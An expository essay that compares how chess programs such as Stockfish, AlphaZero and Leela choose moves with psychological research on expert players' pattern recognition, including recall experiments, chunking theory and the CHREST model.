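# Chess concepts in game-playing neural networks and the pattern recognition of human experts

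## How chess programs search and what AlphaZero's network computes

Chess programs choose a move by scoring positions, and nearly all strong ones also examine positions several moves ahead. For most of computer chess history, people wrote the scoring rules by hand. AlphaZero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaced those rules with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer adjusts during training. AlphaZero's training data came entirely from games it played against itself. Researchers have since found that many concepts of human chess, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), can be read from the network's internal activity. Since the 1940s, psychologists have run experiments on how strong players take in a position. Comparing the two bodies of work requires knowing what the programs compute.

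### Minimax and evaluation functions

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and every position has a score that is positive when White stands better. After A, Black has one reply that leads to +3 and another that leads to −5. After B, the replies lead to +1 or 0. Although A could lead to +3, Black will choose the reply that leads to −5. A is therefore worth −5 and B is worth 0, so White should play B. *Minimax search* extends this rule to any depth. It works backwards from the end of each line to the current position, taking the highest score wherever White moves and the lowest wherever Black moves.

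Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, laid out the method for computers in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He calculated that a machine could not follow every line to the end of the game, which would in principle let it play perfectly. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked a million lines per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

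The search therefore has to stop early and estimate. An *evaluation function* is a rule that scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra knight and five more legal moves, and Black has two extra pawns, the score is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = +1.5. Such a formula fails in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, it credits White with the whole queen, so Shannon applied it only to quiet positions. He also saw weaknesses in searching every line to the same depth, which he called a type A strategy, and proposed a more selective type B.

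Chess programs paired a search with an evaluation for decades. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish 8, an open-source engine from 2016, is a late and very strong example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first paper on AlphaZero, describes Stockfish's evaluation as a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as material, pawn structure, king safety, mobility, the bishop pair and many others. Before applying the sum, the engine runs a short extra search to settle any captures in progress.

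Stockfish 8 searches with *alpha-beta pruning*, which gives the same answer as minimax while examining fewer positions. In the example above, suppose the engine has already found that B is worth 0, and the first reply to A that it examines is worth −5. Black can now hold A to −5 or lower, so A cannot beat B, and the engine can skip A's other replies without changing the result. Stockfish also uses rules of thumb to search promising lines more deeply and stop early on poor ones, so it does not examine everything to a fixed depth as the textbook procedure does.

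Most modern engines keep the tree search but evaluate positions with a small, fast neural network, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Stockfish switched to such a network in 2020. Its older evaluation function remains useful to researchers because the score splits into terms named after human chess concepts, which they can look for inside other programs.

### From board to move in AlphaZero's network

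The input to AlphaZero's network is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. Twelve grids mark where the pieces stand, one for each kind of piece on each side, and two more record repetitions of the position. The stack holds these fourteen grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it, 112 in all. The last seven grids record the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. No grid marks a pinned piece or a weak pawn, so if the network represents such things, it has to compute them from the input.

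McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe what follows as 20 layers, each a *residual block*. Every layer ends with 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. These are the layer's *activations*. A block computes a correction to the activations it receives and adds it to them:

z(l) = ReLU( z(l−1) + g( z(l−1) ) )

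Here z(l) stands for the activations after layer l, g for two convolutions, and ReLU for the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolution computes new numbers for a square from the old numbers on that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights for every square. Information moves one square per convolution, so a bishop on a1 can influence the activations at h8 only after seven convolutions.

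The network has two outputs after its last layer. The *policy output* gives a probability for each legal move. The network considers 73 possible moves from each of the 64 squares (56 along the lines a queen can take, 8 knight jumps, and 9 promotions to a piece other than a queen), or 4,672 in total. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The *value output* is one number that estimates the result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

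A *single pass* is one run from the grids to these two outputs. DeepMind built no search into it. Experiments are needed to determine whether training has produced something like look-ahead inside the layers, meaning computation involving future moves.

### Monte Carlo tree search and self-play

At full strength, AlphaZero uses its network within a *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which builds a tree of positions through many *simulations*. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few previous visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position in a single pass. The search then includes the resulting value in the average for every move along the path and uses the resulting probabilities to guide later simulations. When the search reaches its limit,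 the program plays the move with the most visits.

This procedure averages scores, whereas minimax picks the highest or lowest. In the earlier example, the replies to move A were worth +3 and −5. If the search has tried each reply once, A averages −1. But the search favours replies that are better for Black, so it visits the −5 reply more often. After one visit to the first reply and nine to the second, the average is −4.2, and it keeps moving towards the minimax value of −5. Silver and colleagues prefer averaging because a neural network's scores contain errors, which tend to cancel in an average over many positions, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the root of the tree.

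The policy probabilities also narrow the search. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a match in which AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. The paper calls this selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach". DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), estimates that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a conventional engine tens of millions. By those figures, AlphaZero still searches about a hundred times more than a person. A smaller count is also little evidence that the positions it examines are ones a person would consider.

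Training closes a loop between the network and the search. It begins with random weights, so the first games are close to random play. For every move in a self-play game the program runs 800 simulations and stores three things: the position, the share of visits that each move received (π), and later the result of the game (z). The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

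l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows as the value output v moves further from the actual result. The second is smallest when the policy output p equals the visit shares π. If 600 of 800 simulations went through one move and 200 through another, the network's targets for those moves are 75% and 25%. The third term keeps the weights small. As the network improves, it guides the search better, which in turn produces better targets. In the 2017 paper, this loop ran through 44 million games in about nine hours. McGrath and colleagues ran the training again for a million steps and saved a copy of the network, a *checkpoint*, every thousand steps, which makes it possible to tell when a concept appeared.

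The policy output predicts what an 800-simulation search would choose. A good move from a single pass through the network could come from calculating the line in some form or from recognising a type of position in which past searches chose that sort of move, and the training objective rewards both equally.

### One network, two players

Comparing the network with and without its search requires a measure of strength. An *Elo rating* is a number derived from game results. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

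E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 100 rating points predicts a score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a range for human ratings of roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, count this objective measure of skill among the main attractions of chess for psychology research.

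Chess ratings are meaningful only as differences between players in the same pool. For example, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) report that their network earned a rating of 2299 against other programs and 2895 against people on the website Lichess.

The same paper ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, each in three forms:

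| Way of choosing a move | AlphaZero | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Policy output only | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value output only | 1992 | 2418 |
| MCTS with 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 |

The policy-only player needs one pass through the network per move. A value-only player scores the position after each legal move, which takes about 30 passes on average and is in effect a search one move deep. For AlphaZero, the top and bottom rows differ by 693 points, which predicts a score of about 98% for the version with search. AlphaZero's policy alone found the full solution to 56.1% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% when it used 400 simulations.

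AlphaZero's network plays weaker chess in a single pass than the full engine does with search, even though both use the same weights. McGrath and colleagues examined the network without search to capture what they call the "intuitive" aspect of chess play. Their findings about concepts therefore apply to the network alone, not to the full engine that produced the famous match results.

### Leela and its transformer

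Leela Chess Zero is an engine that volunteers have developed since 2018 using AlphaZero's method. Its networks are free to download, and much of the recent research uses them. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe the same cycle of search, visit counts and training. They also note that Leela plays the policy's top move when its search budget is one position.

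Leela's early networks used convolutions, like AlphaZero's. Convolutions suit Go, where most interactions are between neighbouring stones, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. Leela's developers moved to the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models. A language model stores a list of numbers for each *token*, usually a word or part of a word, while Leela stores one for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, an operation called *attention* lets each square draw information from any other, in amounts that depend on the position, so a rook on a1 can affect the numbers for a8 in one layer.

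This layout helps anyone who wants to look inside. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, relies on the fact that each square has its own representation, which an experimenter can inspect or alter separately. The policy output has the same structure. The network scores a move from the final numbers on two squares only, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. (In that paper "Leela" means the network alone, without MCTS, a usage that can mislead a reader who has the full engine in mind.)

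Most of the interpretability work concerns the T82 network, which has 15 layers, 768 numbers per square and about 109 million weights. Ruoss and colleagues listed T82 as convolutional but noted that its design was undocumented at the time. Sandmann and colleagues describe it as a transformer. A newer network, BT4, also has 15 layers but uses 1,024 numbers per square and has 191 million weights. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which builds on BT4, cautions that the published findings about Leela's inner layers come from the smaller T82. The two designs are similar enough that the findings probably carry over to BT4, but this is an inference.

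Monroe and colleagues matched a version of Leela that used a transformer against one that used a convolutional network of nearly equal size, and the transformer version performed more than 100 Elo points better. Transformer versions of Leela also finished ahead of Stockfish in several computer tournaments. When each network played its policy's first choice after a single pass, the transformer reached a rating of 2374 and the convolutional network reached 2096.

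### What to compare a network with

How human-like a chess network is depends on the *human baseline*, the account of human play it is compared with. One possible baseline is textbook minimax search. A second is expert perception, which is what a skilled player takes from a position within seconds, before deliberate calculation, partly by recognising familiar groups of pieces that psychologists call chunks. The third is a mixture of such recognition and a selective search of a few lines, which players seem to use when they have time to think. A network that finds a strong move in one pass looks much more like a grandmaster's first glance than like minimax. Judging how close the resemblance is therefore requires choosing a suitable baseline for the single pass and another for the full engine.

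## Three human baselines and what each predicts

Shannon's 1950 paper contains a forerunner of each of the three baselines. He was designing a machine, but he drew on early research into human players. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, later used chess programs to study how people think.

### Shannon's two types of program

Shannon's type A program follows every legal move to a fixed depth and chooses a move by minimax. Looking three moves ahead for each side would produce about a billion positions. At a microsecond per position, the program would need more than 16 minutes to choose one move. It would also play weakly, because it would stop at exactly three moves even if one side was in check.

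A type B program makes two changes. It follows a line for at least two moves, then stops once no check or threatened capture remains, or after about ten moves at most. It also scores each move beforehand to decide whether to explore it. Checks, captures and attacking moves score high, while defensive moves score lower. The required score rises as the line gets longer, so the tree narrows with depth.

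The case for selection came partly from how people play. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. One master examined 16 lines and 44 positions in total. Shannon also suggested that a master knows hundreds or thousands of standard situations, and that noticing a similarity to one of them directs calculation towards promising lines. This is roughly the third baseline, in which recognition supplies a few candidate moves and search checks them.

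Shannon also described a machine that would look up the correct move in a "dictionary" of every possible position instead of searching. He rejected the idea because there are roughly 10^43 positions. A human player who relied on recognition alone would face the same problem, and would need patterns that each cover many positions.

Bilalić and colleagues call the strategy of Shannon's proposed machine "decidedly non-human". That description fits type A much better than type B. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A, with some of type B's selectivity.

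### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose there are 30 legal moves per turn, where a turn is one move by one side. Four turns then give 30⁴ = 810,000 lines. If the player considers only three candidate moves per turn, there are 3⁴ = 81 lines. Including intermediate positions, the full tree has 837,930 positions and the selective one has 120.

A player who considers k candidate moves per turn for d turns examines k^d lines. A minimax searcher considers every legal move, a pure recogniser plays the first move that comes to mind without looking ahead, and a selective searcher falls between them. Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces the number of lines a minimax searcher must examine. But with 30 legal moves per turn, even ideal move ordering leaves 30² + 30² − 1 = 1,799 lines at a depth of four turns, about 22 times as many as the selective searcher examines.

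The number of positions human players consider is close to the size of the smaller tree. Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, found no evidence that a player considers more than 100 different positions in an analysis lasting up to about 15 minutes. Players thinking aloud may not mention every position, but Newell and Simon doubted that the true figure could be more than twice their estimate. Programs at the time examined from about 50 to about 800,000 positions. Newell and Simon concluded that those searching thousands of positions were "almost certainly proceeding quite differently from humans".

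A small search tree doesn't have to come from recognition, though. Newell and Simon describe a program that found a checkmate eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches. Its main rule was to first try the moves that left the opponent with the fewest replies. The third baseline is the more specific claim that a player's candidate moves come from familiar patterns.

Selective search can also miss the best move. Suppose the three candidates include the best move nine times out of ten, independently at each turn. The chance that the tree contains the best move at all four turns along the main line is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In the other third of cases, calculating the chosen lines perfectly may not help, because the player never considers the best move on at least one turn. Much of the selective searcher's skill must therefore lie in finding candidates.

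### Simon and Dreyfus on intuition

Simon thought that finding candidate moves required no special faculty. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992). He modelled recognition with *productions*, rules that link a condition to an action. When a cue in the situation matches the condition, memory supplies the action. People have no conscious access to the matching, just as they can recognise a friend without being able to list the features they relied on.

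In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy give a chess example of such a rule: a certain pawn structure around the king prompts a player to consider sacrificing a bishop. The player first finds the idea through slow analysis, but after enough practice, the pattern brings it to mind directly. Simon's chunking theory adds an account of how players store these patterns as chunks.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of artificial intelligence, agreed with Simon that expert intuition is fast, depends on perception and takes a lot of practice, but disagreed about what the expert perceives. In the account he developed with Stuart Dreyfus, a novice follows rules that ignore context, and an expert responds to the whole situation without breaking it into features. On this view, an expert remembers a chess position as a whole that cannot be analysed into parts, and a list of if-then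 rules describes a beginner better than a master.

The Dreyfuses raised a difficulty for Simon. A position contains several chunks, and each may suggest a different move, so he needed to explain how the player chooses one. A program called CHUMP offers a possible answer. It learned from master games to link groups of pieces with moves, then chose among competing moves by a kind of vote, based on how many chunks supported a move and how often the move had gone with each pattern during training. CHUMP could play without look-ahead, but it played poorly.

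Gobet and Chassy attribute CHUMP's low level of play to its lack of look-ahead. They also say that it learned only a small part of what experts presumably know, which includes the links between strategic concepts and plans. Its results therefore don't show how well a much richer recogniser could play.

Dreyfus's account has the opposite gap. He accepts that experts sometimes analyse, but doesn't explain how a holistic impression would guide their calculation. The Dreyfuses described an international master who had to add up dictated numbers during a game and still held his own against a slightly weaker master. Gobet and Chassy point out that the report lacks basic details, such as the difference in skill and how the same players performed without the distraction. They cite larger, controlled experiments by Robbins and colleagues (1995), in which a second task that occupied the players' capacity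 to direct attention substantially reduced the quality of their moves. Those experiments used tactical positions, so they are weaker evidence about slow, strategic play. Gobet and Chassy accept that intuition matters at expert level and object only to the neglect of calculation.

Another of their objections is that Deep Blue reached world-champion strength by search, which Dreyfus had thought impossible without intuition. This counts against his claim about machines but doesn't show how people play, since a program can reach the same strength by a different method.

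The pure recogniser simplifies both men's views. Simon wrote that a master analyses a good deal in a tournament but relies almost wholly on recognition when playing many weaker opponents at once. Gobet's later model, SEARCH, explicitly combines recognition with search. Familiar patterns suggest moves automatically, which helps a player search deeper, but they also let the player evaluate positions confidently and stop sooner. In the model's simulations the first effect is stronger, so average search depth rises with skill.

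### Minimax as a standard of correct play

One argument against using minimax as the human baseline is that it comes from game theory, where it specifies what a player should do against the best possible opposition, and not from measurements of people. Shannon advised against designing a program's strategy "in our own image", because computers are fast and accurate but weak at recognition, and so should rely more on calculation than people do. A network that departs from minimax may therefore play less correctly without playing any less like a human.

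Simon made a related point about behaviour in general by comparing it to a gelatin dessert. The dessert takes the shape of its mould, so we learn almost nothing about gelatin from that shape. Similarly, if people adapted perfectly to every task, a psychologist could work out their behaviour from the task alone. But people have limited memory, knowledge and time, so a prediction has to include those limits.

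Chess endings show how much human play can differ from optimal play. For positions with only a few pieces, computers have worked backwards from checkmate and stored the exact result of every move. Gobet and Chassy describe a study by Peter Jansen of king and queen against king and rook, an ending that textbooks treat as elementary. World-class grandmasters took on average four times as long to win as optimal play requires, and in many cases their errors would have allowed a draw. We can identify these errors by comparing the grandmasters' moves with the minimax solution, but we could not have used that solution to predict them.

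Defenders of the minimax baseline can reply that players do consider the opponent's best answers. Shannon wrote that a human player follows several lines until the position is quiet, evaluates the resulting positions and picks the line that comes out best, assuming the opponent is trying to make it come out worse. Plaat writes that a program's search function simulates the look-ahead many players do in their heads. Newell and Simon also found that people and programs generally evaluate positions only at the ends of lines.

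Players do compare lines as the reply says, but a player can assume the opponent will make the best move without examining every possible move, and a selective searcher can apply minimax to 81 lines as well as to 810,000. Even within those lines, people differ from the textbook procedure. Newell and Simon report that players often judge a final position by a single advantage, such as an open file, whereas programs add up many weighted factors. Players also return to the same move several times and look a little deeper or more carefully each time, which de Groot called *progressive deepening*. Simon argued that people facing complex decisions usually stop searching when they find an option that is good enough.

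### Matching a network with a player

Each human baseline also has to be compared with the right part of the system. McGrath and colleagues looked for "intuitive" play in the network alone, which suggests comparing a single pass through the network with a player's first glance, and the network plus MCTS with deliberation.

A good argument for the first pairing is that in both AlphaZero's policy output and Simon's expert, the results of earlier search become a quick response. The policy output learns from AlphaZero's searches, much as the expert works out a move slowly at first and later retrieves it from memory.

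A network's single pass still doesn't correspond neatly to a human glance. The pass takes in all 64 squares at once and uses the same number of layers for easy and hard positions. A human glance is a series of eye fixations. Gobet and Chassy give the average fixation for masters as 260 milliseconds, so a five-second look allows about 19 fixations, and a master may have started calculating before the five seconds are up. If the network computes with future moves inside its layers, a single pass isn't purely recognition either.

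Deliberation is no easier to match. A researcher could give the engine as much time as the player, but it would examine far more positions. Limiting it to 100 simulations would bring the number of positions close to Newell and Simon's figure, though a simulation chosen by MCTS may not resemble a position that a person stops to consider. A researcher could also match playing strength, but that might pair a single pass through the network with a player who has thought for several minutes. The choice could change how human-like the same network appears, so researchers should state which quantity they hold equal.

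### Similar moves, information and procedures

Two players can resemble each other in the moves they choose, the information they represent, or the procedure they use to get from that information to a move. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that a theory should predict how well someone performs, explain which processes produce the performance, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany it, which requires more than matching answers.

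Agreement on moves is the easiest kind of similarity to measure and to misread, because two players can agree simply by both finding the best move. If a person and a network each find the single best move in 60% of positions, and their successes are independent, they will agree on it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of positions even if they have nothing else in common. In practice some positions are easy for everyone, which pushes agreement higher. Shared mistakes are more informative, because there are usually many inferior moves to choose from, and the quality of the best move cannot explain why both players chose the same inferior one.

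Newell and Simon noticed that players and programs both used concepts such as pins, open files and isolated pawns, but they warned that the concepts might not cover the same cases or play the same role. For example, a program might subtract half a point for an isolated pawn, while a player who sees the pawn starts looking for ways to attack it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method. Their probes can show that a concept correlates with the network's activations, but not that the network uses the concept to choose a move.

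Evidence about procedure has to come from other tests, such as changing the internal activity and observing the effect on the move, or measuring how performance changes with the position or the time limit. The three baselines make different predictions about the results of these tests.

### What each baseline predicts

Strong play under time pressure does not settle whether a player relies on recognition, because an exhaustive searcher would also lose little depth. Simon and others have taken such play as a sign of recognition, and *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) reports that a top grandmaster's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played about six grandmasters at once. Gobet and Chassy put the average time per move at about 180 seconds in standard chess and 5 seconds in speed chess, a 36-fold cut. With 30 possible moves per turn, a search 36 times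 smaller is only about one turn shallower, or about two turns with ideal alpha-beta pruning. The effect of that lost depth on playing strength depends on the position, so the kinds of mistakes that appear under time pressure are a better guide than the size of the drop in skill.

The baselines are easier to tell apart by their errors, because each method fails in a different way. A fixed-depth search misses whatever lies just past its limit. A recogniser can play a standard move in a position where one unusual detail makes that move fail. Shannon warned that a selective program's first screening might discard a move that only looks bad, such as one that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it, even though such moves are often very strong.

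The table describes each baseline in its pure form. It applies to a single pass through the network or to a full engine, as long as either is compared with a human player under suitable conditions.

| Test | Minimax searcher | Pattern recogniser | Selective searcher guided by recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar boards, such as random arrangements of pieces | Little change, because the search covers every legal move in any arrangement | A sharp drop, because few stored patterns match | Poorer candidates and a less efficient search, with calculation making up part of the loss |
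| Time pressure | A search one or two turns shallower that still covers every legal move | Almost no loss once the player has taken in the board | Some loss, mainly where calculation would have overturned the first candidate |
| Internal traces of alternative lines | Traces of all legal moves and replies, including bad ones | None needed | Traces of a few plausible lines, including the opponent's strong replies |
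| Typical errors | Missing a consequence just beyond the depth limit | Playing a usually good move that a detail of the position refutes | Never considering a strong move that looks wrong at first sight |

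## What recall and eye-movement experiments show about expert perception

Much of the evidence about expert perception comes from a memory test in which players see a chess position for a few seconds and then try to recall it. De Groot used this test in the 1940s. When he asked players to think aloud while choosing a move, strong and weaker players searched to similar depths and considered similar numbers of moves, but the strong players did far better on the memory test.

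### The five-second recall task

De Groot showed each player a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then removed it and asked the player to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds, while his weakest subject, a strong club player, placed barely 50%.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. Each looked at a board for five seconds, then reconstructed it from memory with no time limit. On middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the class A player 8 and the beginner 4. On endgame positions with 12 to 15 pieces, the scores were about 8, 7 and 4.

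Chase and Simon then placed the pieces on random squares. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A better general memory would have helped with both kinds of position, so the master's advantage had to come from familiarity with arrangements that occur in real games.

De Groot's masters had recalled 23 or 24 pieces out of 25, far more than the 16 recalled by Chase and Simon's master. Chase and Simon thought the difference came from the positions they had used, because several were from the middle of an exchange and some were from games by weaker players. On nine new positions without an exchange in progress, the master's score rose from 62% to 81%. He recognised the games behind four of the nine within a second, but his recall was only slightly better for those four than for the other five (83% against 79%). Remembering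 whole games therefore can't account for much of his performance.

### Splitting a board into chunks

If short-term memory holds about five items and a master recalls 20 pieces, each item must be a chunk of around four pieces. To identify these chunks, Chase and Simon also had players copy a position that stayed in view, and assumed that a player picked up one chunk per glance. Players rarely took more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance, but averaged about three seconds when they looked at the position again in between. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause longer than two seconds in the recall task as a boundary between chunks.

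Suppose a player rebuilds part of a position in this order (an invented example):

| Piece placed | Seconds since the previous piece | Chunk |
|---|---|---|
| White king on g1 | – | 1 |
| White rook on f1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| White pawns on f2, g2 and h2 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 |
| Black pawn on f7 | 3.1 | 2 |
| Black pawns on e6 and d5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| White queen on c2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| White bishop on d3 | 1.3 | 3 |

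The two long pauses divide the ten pieces into a castled king with its rook and pawns, a chain of pawns that protect one another, and a queen and bishop aiming at h7. The player has to keep track of only three items.

Pauses could also reflect hesitation or the time needed to pick up a piece, so Chase and Simon checked whether pieces within a chunk were related on the board. They recorded which of five relations held between successive pieces: attack, defence, adjacent squares, same colour and same type. Two pieces picked at random from a position have none of these relations 32% of the time. In the recall task, the figure was 26% for pieces separated by a long pause and only 3% for pieces separated by a short one. In the example, the long pause falls between the pawn on d5 and the queen on c2, which have none of the five relations.

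Most of the master's chunks were ordinary, and 60 of the 77 in 14 positions contained a pawn chain, a castled king or a cluster of pieces of the same colour. His first chunk in a middlegame position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled more chunks per position (7.7, against 5.7 and 5.3). Chase and Simon had not expected this, because if everyone has the same short-term memory, skill should change the size of the chunks and not their number. They suggested that the master either grouped his chunks into larger units or worked out some placements from general knowledge.

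The earlier study needed repeating because it tested only one master, who was not very active in chess at the time. Its players also picked up several pieces at once, so the number they could hold in one hand may have limited the measured chunk size. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1998) used a new procedure that removed this problem. They again found that the two-second boundary separated related from unrelated pieces, but their masters' chunks were substantially larger than in the earlier study. In a related experiment that Gobet describes, masters' chunks reached 15 pieces.

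Chunk boundaries depend on the method used to identify them. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) ignored pauses and counted pieces as a chunk if a player recalled them together on two successive attempts. One participant recalled the same six pieces together both times, so they counted as one chunk. The two-second rule split them into three because the player had paused before the black king and the black rook. The study compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. The groups differed on almost every measure of chunking in real positions, and among the rated players, the largest chunk tended to be bigger for stronger players. The link between skill and large chunks therefore doesn't depend on the two-second rule.

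### From a recognised pattern to a move

Chunking theory explains both masters' memory advantage and how they find good moves quickly. A player sorts the pieces on the board through a *discrimination net*, a branching series of tests, such as whether a certain piece stands on a certain square. Gobet gives the theory's estimates as 10 milliseconds for each test and 8 seconds to learn a new chunk. A player can therefore recognise a familiar pattern almost at once, but can't learn a new one in a five-second look. Short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the label gives access to the pieces stored in long-term memory.

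The chunk also works as the condition in one of Simon's productions, or condition-action rules, so recognising it brings a move or plan to mind. Recognition guides the rest of the calculation too, because the player imagines the move, recognises new chunks in the resulting position and gets further suggestions from them.

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that most of the chunks in the 1973 study consisted of pawns, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon reply that players can infer from the pawn structure where the other pieces belong. For example, a player facing an isolated pawn has reason to put a knight on the square in front of it. They concede that Holding may have been partly right that chunks of four or five pieces are too small to be very informative.

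Holding also disputed how many chunks a master needs. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin had written a program called MAPP that recalled positions better than a class A player but worse than a master. Extrapolating from its results, they estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Holding thought 2,500 might be enough if players could recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Later experiments tested this with positions that were reflected or shifted by several squares. Players recalled these less well, which suggests that human chunks are at least partly specific to particular squares. Shifting a local pattern should affect AlphaZero's early layers less, because their convolutions apply the same weights across the board.

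### Templates and the CHREST program

According to the original theory, everything a player retains from a five-second look is in short-term memory, so a distracting task should erase it. Neil Charness tested this in 1976 by making players wait 30 seconds before recalling a position, in some conditions while doing another task. Gobet reports that performance fell by only 6 to 8%. Even finding the best move in a different position did not significantly reduce recall. In later experiments, players saw several boards in a row for a few seconds each and could generally recall four or five of them with reasonable accuracy. This is hard to explain if each board is stored as several small chunks and short-term memory holds only about seven.

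Another problem was that small groups of pieces don't explain why masters describe positions in terms of openings and plans. Gobet and Simon's *template theory* addresses both problems. When a player meets a type of position often enough, a chunk can grow into a *template*, with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. The core might contain the castled king and central pawns typical of an opening, and a slot might record where a bishop has gone. Templates can also link to plans, typical moves and other templates. Filling a slot stores information in long-term memory, where a distracting task is less likely to erase it. A player can keep several boards in mind by remembering one template for each.

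The computer program CHREST turns part of this theory into exact predictions. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters describe how it learns by moving a simulated eye around positions from a database of about 50,000 master-game positions. The eye takes in only the squares within two squares of its fixation point. When a pattern contains more than the program has stored for it, the program adds the missing detail, and when the pattern conflicts with what is stored, it creates a new branch in its discrimination net. Gobet and Waters trained 16 versions with between 100 and 300,000 nodes to represent different levels of skill.

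In the recall test, CHREST looks at a position for five simulated seconds and can hold three chunks or templates in short-term memory. Filling a template slot takes 250 milliseconds, so it can fill at most 20 slots in that time. A template typically stores about ten pieces, so three can cover most of a board.

Gobet and Waters kept the settings from an earlier study and did not adjust them to fit the new data, which makes a successful prediction more impressive. But the version of the program they describe learns only patterns of pieces and sequences of moves. It does not yet include the links to plans that are needed for template theory to explain what masters understand about a position.

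### Why experts keep a small advantage on random boards

Experts recall random chess positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks long repeated Chase and Simon's 1973 finding that they do not. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compiles 13 experiments in which players saw random boards for ten seconds or less. The strongest group outperformed the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur with a probability of 14/8,192, or about 0.0017. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only one player at each skill level. The advantage is roughly one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions, and most of the individual studies were too small to detect it reliably.

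To explain why masters recall random boards better, Gobet and Simon favour the idea that these boards contain a few familiar patterns by chance, and that masters recognise more of them because they know more patterns. Their computer simulations support this, since recall of random boards improved as the program learned more chunks. The masters' advantage does not seem to come from guessing more. In one experiment with five-second looks, they averaged 1.0 wrong placement per random board, against 3.1 for the next strongest group and 3.4 for class A players. These differences were not statistically significant, but more guessing would be expected to produce more wrong placements.

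Masters are also better than novices at saying whether a square such as e4 is light or dark, and this knowledge of the board could help them remember unusual arrangements. They may look deliberately for structure, too. *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess* (Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk, 2013) gives the example of three white pawns on a diagonal starting at a1, which a player can remember as a line even though pawns never stand on the first rank in a game. The study's brain scans suggested that experts search more actively for groups on random boards than on normal ones. This search brought little benefit in the task, which was to notice when an image repeated. Experts were right 89% of the time on random boards and weaker players 86%, a difference that was not significant.

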